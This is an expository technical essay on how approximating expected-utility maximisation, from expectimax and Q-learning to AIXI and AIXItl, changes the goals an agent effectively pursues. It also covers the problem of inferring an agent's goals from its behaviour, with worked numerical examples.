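# How approximating expected-utility maximisation changes the goals an agent pursues

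## The ideal maximiser and why it cannot be run

Expected-utility maximisation is the standard formal account of rational choice. An agent has a utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and beliefs that assign a probability to each outcome given each possible act. The rational act is the one with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists use the rule to describe people, and AI researchers use it to specify what a machine should do. Nobody can carry out the full calculation outside toy problems, so every working agent maximises something similar that takes less computation.

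Replacing expected utility with a quantity that is easier to compute can change what an agent pursues. Some substitutes only make the agent worse at achieving what its designers specified, while others make it reliably pursue something else. Three terms help distinguish these cases. The *stated objective* is the utility or reward function that designers give the agent to maximise, including its rule for adding up over time. The *ideal maximiser* is the agent that would choose the course of action with the highest expected value under the stated objective, however much computation that took. The *surrogate objective* is the quantity that an approximate algorithm actually maximises instead. Every surrogate alters some part of the ideal calculation, so this section describes that calculation first.

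### A decision tree in numbers

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a reward. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. The *value* of a policy at a given point is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows that policy. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts when it chooses. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay.

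Take a farming agent with two steps to live. If it harvests now it gets a reward of 4, and then 1 at the second step whatever happens. If it waits it gets nothing now, sees what the weather does, and then chooses between harvesting and selling the field:

| Weather after waiting | Probability | Reward for harvesting | Reward for selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 10 | 3 |
| Drought | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |

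The ideal maximiser works backwards from the end. The best action after rain is harvesting, which yields 10, and the best action after drought is selling, which yields 3. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, while harvesting now is worth 4 + 1 = 5, so the ideal maximiser waits.

The value of waiting depends partly on the agent seeing the weather before it chooses its second action. If it had to commit to that action beforehand, the best it could do after waiting would be to harvest regardless, for 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, which is 0.8 less than it gets when it can react. The choice between harvesting now and waiting also depends on the agent's horizon and discount factor. With a horizon of one step, harvesting now is worth 4 and waiting 0, so the agent harvests at once. With two steps and a discount factor of 0.5, harvesting now is worth 4.5 and waiting 3.6, so it again harvests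 at once. The rewards and beliefs are the same in all these cases.

### Expectimax, the Bellman equation and Q-learning

The general version of this backward calculation is called *expectimax*, because it alternates between taking an expectation over what the environment might do and taking a maximum over what the agent might do. Write *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action and *e* for a percept, meaning an observation together with its reward *r*. Let μ be the probability that the environment produces given percepts in response to given actions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the rule for an agent that knows μ. With a discount factor added, the action at step *t* is

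$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k\Big)\,\mu(e_{t:m}\mid h,a_{t:m})$$

where *m* is the last step the agent counts. Each maximum sits inside the sums over earlier percepts, which is how the formula lets the agent react to the weather before it acts again.

One can fold the long chain into a single step that refers to itself. If *V\*(h)* is the value of acting optimally from history *h* onwards, then

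$$V^*(h)=\max_a\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a)\,\big[\,r+\gamma V^*(hae)\,\big]$$

The *Bellman equation* defines the value of a situation as the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the situation that follows. It saves computation when a short description of the present, called a *state*, contains everything relevant about the past. A chess position is almost such a state, since the moves that led to it hardly matter, and the agent needs to work out the value of each position only once. In Hutter's general setting, the state is the complete history, which never recurs, so the agent cannot reuse the values it has computed.

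An agent that does not know μ can still learn these values from experience. The standard way is *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate *Q(s,a)* of the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it nudges the estimate towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *s′* is the next state and α is a learning rate. Suppose the farming agent, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1, estimates the value of waiting at 5. It waits, gets 0, and sees rain, after which its estimate for the best next action is 10. The estimate for waiting rises to 5 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 5.5. If it waits again and sees drought, with an estimate of 3 for the best next action, the estimate for waiting falls to 5.25. Over many seasons, if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace,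 the estimate settles at 7.2, even though the agent never had the weather probabilities.

### AIXI

Q-learning needs a manageable set of states and many repetitions. For an agent dropped into an arbitrary unknown world, with one life and no repeats, the best-known definition of an ideal maximiser is Hutter's AIXI. It keeps the expectimax rule and replaces the unknown μ with a mixture ξ of every environment that a computer program could generate:

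$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu\propto 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Each ν is one candidate environment, and *K(ν)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Every extra bit halves the starting weight, which favours simple explanations, but experience can overturn this preference. Suppose a 10-bit program gives each percept a probability of one half, while a 13-bit program predicts every percept with certainty. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight of the longer one. After three percepts their weights are equal, and after ten the longer program has 128 times the weight of the shorter one.

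The mixture predicts very well. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) restates a theorem of Ray Solomonoff, who devised the scheme for passive prediction. If a computable process generates the data, the expected total squared prediction error over an infinite sequence is finite, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for that process. Acting well is harder than predicting well, and AIXI is ideal only by its own beliefs. The same paper points out that AIXI does not explore enough to overcome the bias of its starting weights, so its performance need not approach that of an agent that knew the true environment. If those weights make an untried action look terrible, for example, AIXI may never try it.

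With that qualification, AIXI remains the reference point for the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-authored, still treats universal AI as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. The stated objective does not have to be a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces that sum with a general utility function over whole histories, though the known computability properties carry over to only some such functions.

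### The cost of planning

Even with μ known, expectimax is hopelessly expensive. Each step multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions times the number of possible percepts, so a brute-force search must visit

$$(\text{actions}\times\text{percepts})^{\text{horizon}}$$

endings. With two actions and two percepts, ten steps give about a million endings, which is nothing. With ten actions and ten percepts, twenty steps give 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion endings a second would need some 300 trillion years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a hundred times faster buys exactly one more step.

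Structure in the problem can reduce the computation needed. When the agent sees the full state and states recur, the Bellman equation allows planning in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states, although that number can itself be astronomical, as in chess. Planning is much harder when part of the state is hidden. Leike and Hutter cite results that deciding whether any policy beats a given value is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Over an unlimited horizon, they cite results that planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm handles every case.

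### Why no program computes AIXI

More computing power would not make AIXI possible to run, because no program can compute it. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* for every choice of universal programming language used to measure program length, and for both finite lifetimes and infinite lifetimes with discounting.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some program computed AIXI's choices. Then one could write an environment that runs this program to predict the agent's actions, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program outputs, and gives reward 1 at every step from its first deviation onwards. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight *w* in AIXI's mixture. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, so as it keeps receiving zero reward, the value it expects falls towards zero and eventually below *w*.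 But every percept has matched this environment exactly, so its weight has not dropped, and deviating would earn full reward in it. Deviating is therefore worth at least *w*, so AIXI would be passing over a better action, which contradicts its definition.

Uncomputable quantities differ in how closely a computer can approach them. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program can keep revising its answer so that it converges on the right one, even if the program never indicates when it has done so. The classic example is whether a given program will ever halt. A second program can run the first, answer "no" while it is still running, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The final answer is always right, but someone who sees a "no" can't tell whether it is final. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ideal that isn't can't guide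 practical work.

AIXI's beliefs meet this standard. A computer can run all candidate programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it reproduces the history, so its estimate of ξ only rises towards the true value. Turning those beliefs into a choice raises two difficulties, the first of which is ties. If the values of two actions agree to a hundred decimal places so far, the agent may never be able to compute whether they are equal or differ at the next place. It can avoid this problem by seeking only an *ε-optimal* policy, one whose value is always within a small margin ε of the best. The agent refines its estimates until they are accurate enough for that margin, then takes the action that looks best.

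The other difficulty has more to do with goals. Some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing percepts, which means that the environment ends. Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon, the *iterative* one, takes the limit of ever longer futures, so it counts rewards only in futures that never end. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. An agent using the iterative definition chooses the tiny reward. A *recursive* definition, in the style of the Bellman equation, counts every reward received, so an agent using it chooses the 1. The two definitions agree wherever the environment is certain to continue. Even without any approximation, then, the way an infinite sum is defined can turn a reward maximiser into an agent that gives up almost all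 its reward to keep its environment running.

The choice of definition also decides how far a computer can get. For an infinite discounted horizon, the results of Leike and Hutter come out as follows:

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | not limit computable, for some universal machines | not limit computable, for some universal machines and some ε |
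| AIXI, recursive value | not computable; at most one level above limit computable | limit computable, but not computable for some universal machines and some ε |

The paper's statement that AIXI "is not limit computable" thus depends on the iterative definition and on particular universal machines. The positive result, in the last row, holds for every universal machine, and the margin ε may shrink towards zero over time. But this result is of little practical help in building an agent, because a limit-computable ε-optimal AIXI gives a provisional action whenever one stops it, with no bound on how wrong that action is or how long a good one will take. The uncomputability comes from the mixture over all programs, since an agent that already knows its environment, as in the first row, needs only the computation to plan.

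AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not among them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the true environment contains other AIXI agents, the mixture's predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge on the truth.

### What an approximation can replace

A runnable agent has to cut the calculation somewhere. For environments that do not end, a version of AIXI that stops looking after step *m* and fills in a guess for the rest takes the action

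$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k+\gamma^{\,m-t+1}\hat V\Big]\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e_{t:m}\mid h,a_{t:m})$$

where *w_ν(h)* is the weight of environment ν after history *h*, and *V̂* is the guess at the value of whatever lies beyond step *m*. Designers can economise on any of six parts:

- The set of environments, 𝓜. An agent can consider a handful of models, or only one, in place of every program.
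- The maximum. It can compare a few candidate actions or policies; Hutter's computable variant AIXItl, for instance, picks among programs of limited length and running time by the value each can prove for itself.
- The expectation, that is, the sums over percepts. A few hundred sampled futures can stand in for all of them.
- The depth, *m*.
- The value beyond that depth, *V̂*, which an agent may set to zero or estimate from experience, as Q-learning does.
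- The weights on time, γ, which designers often choose because they make the mathematics converge or the training stable.

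## When an approximation counts as a change of goal

Each of these six approximations gives the agent a different quantity to maximise. This does not necessarily change the agent's goal, because a limited agent with the original goal can make exactly the same choices as an agent with an unusual goal.

### Stated objective, surrogate objective and effective goal

The word "goal" can mean three things here. The stated objective is the one the designers wrote down, the surrogate objective is the one the program maximises, and the *effective goal* is the one that best explains and predicts what the agent does across many situations. An engineer can find the stated objective in the specification and work out the surrogate from the code, but has to infer the effective goal from the agent's behaviour.

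A surrogate objective affects an agent's behaviour only where it ranks the options differently from the stated objective. Suppose designers tell a delivery robot to minimise its total travel time, but its program minimises the time it spends on the next two streets. If the quickest route through a town always starts with the quickest two streets, the robot drives exactly as an ideal maximiser would, and the stated objective predicts its route well. In a town where the quickest route takes a slow side street to a motorway, a robot running the same program never reaches the motorway, and the two-street objective predicts its route better.

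An agent's effective goal can also differ from the quantity that training maximises. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that an agent trained by reinforcement learning often does not adopt the reward as its effective utility function, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training. Some learning updates do not follow any objective.

### Random error and systematic divergence

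Suppose an agent runs for three steps and must choose between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately, and option B gives a reward of 3 at the third step. The stated objective is the total reward over all three steps, so the ideal maximiser chooses B.

Researchers often model an imperfect agent as a noisy one, which picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(α × value), where α sets how reliable the agent is. If B is worth 3 and the alternative is worth 1, an agent with α = 1 picks B with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Its mistakes produce an average *value loss* of about 0.24 per choice, which is the gap in value under the stated objective between the ideal policy and the agent's own. But someone who watches a thousand choices will see about 880 Bs and correctly conclude that the agent favours B.

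A planner that looks only two steps ahead sees a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, so it always picks A and gets 2 less than it would from B. The longer someone watches it, the more it seems to prefer A. Raising B's reward to 300 would almost eliminate the noisy agent's mistakes but wouldn't change the two-step planner's choice.

An observer who treats a systematic divergence as noise will get the agent's preferences wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that predicts continued smoking may be very accurate and still be wrong about what this person values.

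But a consistent direction does not prove that the goal is different. An agent that wrongly believes B pays nothing will also pick A every time.

### The computation test and the information test

The two-step planner picks A, and so does an agent that has unlimited computing power but values only the first two steps. This second agent knows that B yields 3 at the third step but gives it no weight. We can tell the two apart by giving each agent more computation or by truthfully telling it what B yields. If the agent then switches to B, its earlier choice looks like a mistake about how to achieve its goal. If it stays with A, the choice seems to reflect the goal itself.

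How a limited planner responds depends on its design. Its search may go as deep as the computing budget allows or stop at a fixed depth of two. It may count everything beyond the cut-off as zero or use an estimate that it can revise as it learns.

| Agent | Value beyond the cut-off | Choice with more computation | Choice after hearing what B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth grows with the budget | Revisable estimate | B | B |
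| Depth grows with the budget | Zero | B | A |
| Depth fixed at two | Revisable estimate | A | B |
| Depth fixed at two | Zero | A | A |
| Unlimited, values two steps only | Zero, by its objective | A | A |

The computation test works only if the extra computation goes into the part of the calculation that the designers cut short, leaves the reward function unchanged, and is large enough. If B's reward came at the fortieth step, an agent given enough computation to look three steps ahead would still pick A, and we could learn nothing about its goal from that choice. Faster hardware adds so few steps to a brute-force search that, for many agents, the test can only be a thought experiment about the algorithm.

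The information test assumes that the agent understands the message, believes it and can use it in its calculations. A planner that counts everything beyond its cut-off as zero can't use a message about what happens after that point. The test also assumes that the message changes only what the agent knows. An agent that simply takes whichever option someone has just mentioned would switch to B too, so a careful tester would also mention some options that are not worth taking. If the two-step planner already has an accurate model of its environment, B's payment follows from that model, and the tester is giving it the result of a calculation it never finished.

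Both tests would classify smoking as the smoker's goal, because the smoker knows the facts and has had years to think about them. The tests therefore don't help much with this case. Evans and colleagues would treat the smoking as possible time-inconsistency, in which an agent abandons its own earlier plan even though it has learned nothing new.

### Has the two-step planner's goal changed?

One can hold that the planner's goal never changed and that it is mistaken about how to reach it. A chess player who overlooks a forced mate was still trying to win. If we counted every failure as evidence of a different goal, we could never say that anyone had failed. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which 18-month-old infants offered help to adults after watching their plans fail, which suggests that people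 reason this way from an early age. An assistant that treated each failure as what the person wanted would help them fail again. In the planner's case, the reward function still assigns 3 to the third step, and a deeper search would act on it.

One objection to this view is that a deeper search would be a different program, which a planner with a fixed depth of two will never run, and that one can excuse any behaviour by imagining a sufficiently improved agent. Defenders can answer that they mean one specific improvement, which is to extend the search and leave the reward function unchanged. This answer works well when the code keeps reward and search separate, but badly for a fixed-depth planner that counts everything beyond the cut-off as zero, because "stop adding after step two" is the same instruction whether one treats it as part of the planning or part of the reward. Defenders can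 then appeal only to what the designers intended, and the agent's goal may differ from the designers' goal.

The rival view is that the goal has changed, because people credit a system with goals to help them predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. By this standard the planner pursues two-step reward. That objective correctly predicts that the planner will turn down 3 at the third step, turn down 300, and accept a disaster at the third step in return for 1 now, whereas total reward gives the wrong prediction in all three cases.

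A critic can object that predictive success is too weak a test, because the objective "do whatever this agent does" predicts perfectly and would turn every slip into a goal. The usual remedy is to accept only objectives that, like two-step reward, are much shorter than a list of the agent's choices and also predict choices that nobody used to formulate them.

A harder problem is that the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour depends on which situations one includes. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that someone connects to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It then cools the room it was built to warm, so "keeps the room warm" predicts its behaviour only while the wiring stays the same. Similarly, two-step reward predicts the choices of a planner whose search depth grows with its computing budget only until someone gives it a faster computer. "Total reward, searched as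 far as the budget allows" predicts its choices before and after the change. So for planners whose choices change with more computation or information, the predictive standard favours the view that they make mistakes about how to achieve their goal. For a planner that responds to neither, two-step reward is at least as good a description as any other.

Someone could also deny that there are any facts about an agent's goals beyond its behaviour. On this view, if two descriptions agree on everything an agent would do, in every situation and under every test, they differ only in wording. The fixed-depth planner that assigns zero value to everything beyond the cut-off and the unlimited agent that values only the first two steps are close to such a case.

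Two objections have some force: the programs differ internally even if their choices don't reveal it, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, since steering it to B would benefit a limited planner but not an agent that values only two steps. A defender can reply that a program's internals also have to be interpreted before any part of them can be called a goal, and that nobody can say what would help an agent without first deciding what its goal is. The defender can also appeal to a theorem that applies to every agent, including those that respond to the tests.

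### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who wants to work out what a person values. They split the person into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a procedure that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and limits. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They also suppose that the observer already knows π, that is, what the person would do in every state, so further observation could not help.

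Their opening theorem shows that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, namely the planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on an earlier result that, whatever policy a would-be helper follows, some reward function makes the helper's value loss at least half as large as the worst possible. Behaviour alone cannot rule out that this reward function is the true one.

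Scientists face this kind of ambiguity all the time, and they usually deal with it by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, the same measure that AIXI uses to weight its environments. The two-step planner shows what goes wrong. All of these pairs produce its behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
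|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead | Every step counts |
| Plans perfectly | Only the first two steps count |
| Returns this policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever this policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Looks two steps ahead and picks the worst option | Every step counts, with all signs reversed |

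Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the third, fourth and fifth degenerate, because they merely repackage the policy. These pairs are also about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying a planner to its reward function yields the policy, so adding a few instructions to a program for any compatible pair turns it into a program for the policy. The description of a compatible pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, and a degenerate pair can be described by adding only a few instructions to that shortest description.

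The last pair in the table is more troubling. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it leaves the behaviour exactly the same and adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants something and pursues it fairly well from one that wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

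These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. One could invent a language that encodes the intended pair as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a reward are short, and this restriction seems mild.

They also conjecture that the pair people would endorse for a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. A full account of a person's irrationality would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible for people, but for an artificial planner with a short program,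 the intended pair may be about as short as any other, in which case simplicity would not distinguish it from the alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer cannot break the tie by penalising slow programs as well as long ones, because the planner that ignores its input takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function also fails, since zero everywhere is as simple as a reward function can be. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails too, since choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is about as simple as planning gets.

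Examining an agent's internal workings may reveal its goal better than observing its behaviour alone. In one example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet with a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Someone who could read her algorithm and saw that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance exceeds one half would naturally conclude that she wants money. That conclusion depends on the variable labelled "chance of winning" actually representing that chance, which is easier to establish for a program that people wrote than for a brain.

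Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* to infer what people prefer, not that people have no preferences. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and no amount of observation can supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann liken this to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

### Inferring goals by modelling the agent's limits

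Researchers who infer goals in practice make such assumptions explicitly. Evans and colleagues assume that an agent may hold false beliefs and may weight a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), which makes nearby temptations hard to resist. They work out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best fit what the agent did. In one of their examples, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to the café that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that allows only for noise infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and took the detour by accident. Their model explains the detour as a precaution against temptation and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

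When they showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café. This closely matches the model, but it is also compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason this way. Another of their experiments gives clearer support. They told 120 people that the agent knew the facts and showed them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. These people rated explanations about giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, above the alternatives.

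Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model limited computation directly. Their agent draws a random search budget, explores that many states using a rough estimate of the distance to its goal, follows the best partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out. The observer keeps many hypotheses about the agent's goal and current plan, and reweights them after each move. In one maze, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, although it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but the observer still identifies the gem as its goal.

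Earlier models of short-sighted agents assigned zero reward to everything beyond a time horizon. In a maze where only gems give reward, such an agent would expect nothing from any move until it was close to a gem, so its early moves would reveal nothing about its goal. If the agent instead roughly estimates the reward beyond the horizon, it moves with a direction from the start, and even its errors are evidence of its goal.

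In these 2020 experiments, the method ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of maze problems by three-quarters of the way through. A standard method did so in 33 per cent, no better than guessing among the three gems. The first method scored 79 per cent on mazes that five human volunteers had navigated. But its accuracy depended on what it assumed about how the agent planned. In a block-stacking task with five possible goals, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agent used a cruder distance estimate than the method assumed.

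This work does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it supplies the kind of assumption they say an observer needs. The observer starts with a list of between three and twenty possible goals, none of which is "zero everywhere" or "avoid the gem", and assumes that the planner tries to reach its goal. The work does show that fairly modest assumptions can be enough to recover a goal from a failed plan.

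The computation and information tests need a similar assumption. We could treat the tests as further situations and add the agent's responses to its policy, but the larger policy would again fit every reward function. A switch to B is evidence that the goal is unchanged only if we assume that the extra computation improved the planning and did not change the reward. Engineers who have enlarged one known part of a program have good reason to assume this, so we have better grounds for attributing errors to designed planners than to people.

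### Predicting an approximate maximiser

Even an observer who knows the agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the utility function and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. They ask which actions the observer can rule out after that environment changes.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the environment changes when patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two different causal models fit all the training data equally well. After the change, the first treatment succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2 under one model, while the figures are 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. An agent that maximises success would choose the first treatment if it had learned the first model and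 the second treatment if it had learned the other, and an observer cannot tell from its past behaviour which it learned. An observer who took a surprising choice here for a change of goal would be mistaken. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about certain variables has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any action.

They extend the analysis to agents that maximise only approximately, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1. An observer can rule out action *d\** for such an agent only if some alternative *d* beats it by more than a margin λ under every causal model *M* that fits the data:

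$$\min_{M}\big(\mathbb{E}_M[\text{utility}\mid d]-\mathbb{E}_M[\text{utility}\mid d^*]\big)>\lambda$$

An observer can rule out fewer of an agent's choices when the agent maximises less exactly. For example, if the data show that one action has an advantage of at least 0.1 over another, the observer can rule out the worse action for a perfect maximiser but not for an agent with λ = 0.2.

The margin λ suits an agent that overlooks small differences, but not the two-step planner, whose loss grows with the reward from B. To cover that planner, λ would have to be as large as the biggest reward that could lie beyond the cut-off, and the observer could rule out almost nothing with a margin that wide. Describing the planner as an exact maximiser of two-step reward yields much sharper predictions, which is a practical reason to identify the surrogate when an agent errs in a consistent direction.

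Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a proxy the observer cannot see. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the known utility function, past behaviour places no limit on what the agent will prefer in the new environment. If the proxy indicates health at least 90 per cent of the time when the known measure does, the data guarantee that the first treatment's advantage, as the agent measures it, is no lower than −0.64. The bound would be −0.4 if the agent pursued the known measure itself and −1 if the observer knew nothing about the proxy. All three bounds are below zero, so the observer could not rule out that the agent would prefer the second treatment.

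## AIXItl: choosing the policy that can prove the most

AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, considers only programs of length at most *l* that run for at most time *t* per step. At each step it takes the action of the program with the highest provable value, which may not be the program with the highest actual value.

### Limiting the policies instead of the environments

Hutter first considers a more obvious approximation, which keeps AIXI's planning rule and limits the length and running time of the environment programs in its mixture. He rejects it because the agent would still have to search the whole decision tree. Such an agent would beat any brute-force planner if it had 2^*l* times as much computation as the planner. But this would be a small achievement, because a brute-force chess program plays very badly when given a reasonable amount of time.

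Hutter therefore limits the policies to programs of length at most *l*, of which there are about 2^*l*. A good chess program takes shortcuts, and if it is short and fast enough, it is one of these programs. An agent could run them all in each cycle (Hutter's term for a time step) and use the best output. Hutter calls this a "best vote" and compares it to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. He introduced the idea in a 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

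The hard part is recognising the best output. The natural measure is *V^p_ξ(h)*, the reward expected under AIXI's beliefs ξ if program *p* chooses every action from history *h* onwards. No program can compute this exactly, for the same reason no program can compute AIXI.

### Claims that never overstate

Hutter's solution is to make every program output two things in each cycle, an action and a number *w*, its *claimed value*. A program that always output an enormous *w* would win every vote, so he admits only *valid approximations*, which never overstate their value:

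$$\mathrm{VA}(p):\qquad w^p(h)\le V^p_\xi(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

A program may understate its value by any amount. For example, a program that always outputs *w* = 0 is valid, since Hutter assumes rewards are never negative.

The condition forbids a program from claiming more than this value but lets it claim less, because a computer can approximate the value, like ξ, only from below. A program can add up its weighted rewards in some of the environments that fit the history and stop at any point with a valid lower bound, since the environments it has not run can only add to the total. To establish an upper bound, it would have to rule out large rewards in every environment it has not run, including those that may never finish computing.

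No experiment can verify VA(*p*), because the condition covers every possible history. AIXItl instead requires a formal proof of VA(*p*), at most *l_P* bits long. The proof covers the program in general, but the program must still calculate a particular *w* in each cycle, within time *t*. So a policy's provable value at a given moment is the highest *w* that any admitted program following that policy produces in time.

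### The algorithm and its cost

Hutter's algorithm, which he calls *p\**, runs as follows:

1. Generate every string of *l_P* bits, check which ones are proofs that some program is a valid approximation, and keep those programs.
2. Discard any program longer than *l*.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the actual history for at most *t* steps. If one fails to finish, set its claim to 0 and its action to anything at all.
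4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

The first two steps run only once and take time proportional to *l_P*² · 2^*l_P*. Each cycle after that takes time proportional to 2^*l* · *t*. With *l* = 100, about twelve characters of text, the agent may have to run about 10³⁰ programs before every action. Proofs are usually much longer than the programs they are about, and with *l_P* = 1,000 the setup would take about 10³⁰⁷ operations. Hutter acknowledges that the setup time limits the practical significance of his time bound, and thinks a direct implementation is possible for toy environments at best.

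### What the optimality theorem ranks

Hutter's theorem about this algorithm uses an *effective intelligence order*, in which one program is effectively more or equally intelligent than another if its claimed value is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. The theorem is that *p\** is effectively more or equally intelligent than any program *p* of length at most *l* and computation time per cycle at most *t* for which there is a proof of VA(*p*) of length at most *l_P*.

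The proof is that *p\** runs every such *p* and adopts the highest claim among the programs it runs, so its claim is never lower than *p*'s. The proof uses true value only in requiring the admitted programs to be valid. The theorem does not establish that *p\** earns at least as much reward as *p*.

The abstract of Hutter's paper describes AIXItl as "effectively more intelligent than any other" agent with the same time and length limits. This description omits the proof requirement, and a reader who doesn't know the technical meaning of "effectively" will read it as a claim about performance.

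### How a policy worth 10 loses to a policy worth 6

Suppose that only two environments in the mixture pay anything, each with a weight of ¼. A program can simulate the first within time *t* but not the second. Policies A and B earn these total rewards:

| Policy | Reward in the fast environment | Reward in the slow environment | True value | Provable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 24 | 10 | 4 |
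| B | 20 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The ideal maximiser follows A, which is worth ¼ × 16 + ¼ × 24 = 10. AIXItl follows B, because the slow environment contributes nothing to either claim. The value loss is 4. Raising A's reward in the slow environment from 24 to 24,000 would make A worth over 6,000 but leave AIXItl's choice unchanged.

In general, provable value is true value minus a gap that depends on how hard the policy is to certify:

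$$w^p(h)=V^p_\xi(h)-g^p(h),\qquad g^p(h)\ge 0$$

The gap is 6 for A and 1 for B. Maximising *w* means maximising value minus this gap, so behaviour shifts towards policies whose value is easy to prove. If the program AIXItl selects stays in control, it earns at least its claim, which is at least the best policy's claim, so it loses at most the best policy's gap in value, which is 6 here.

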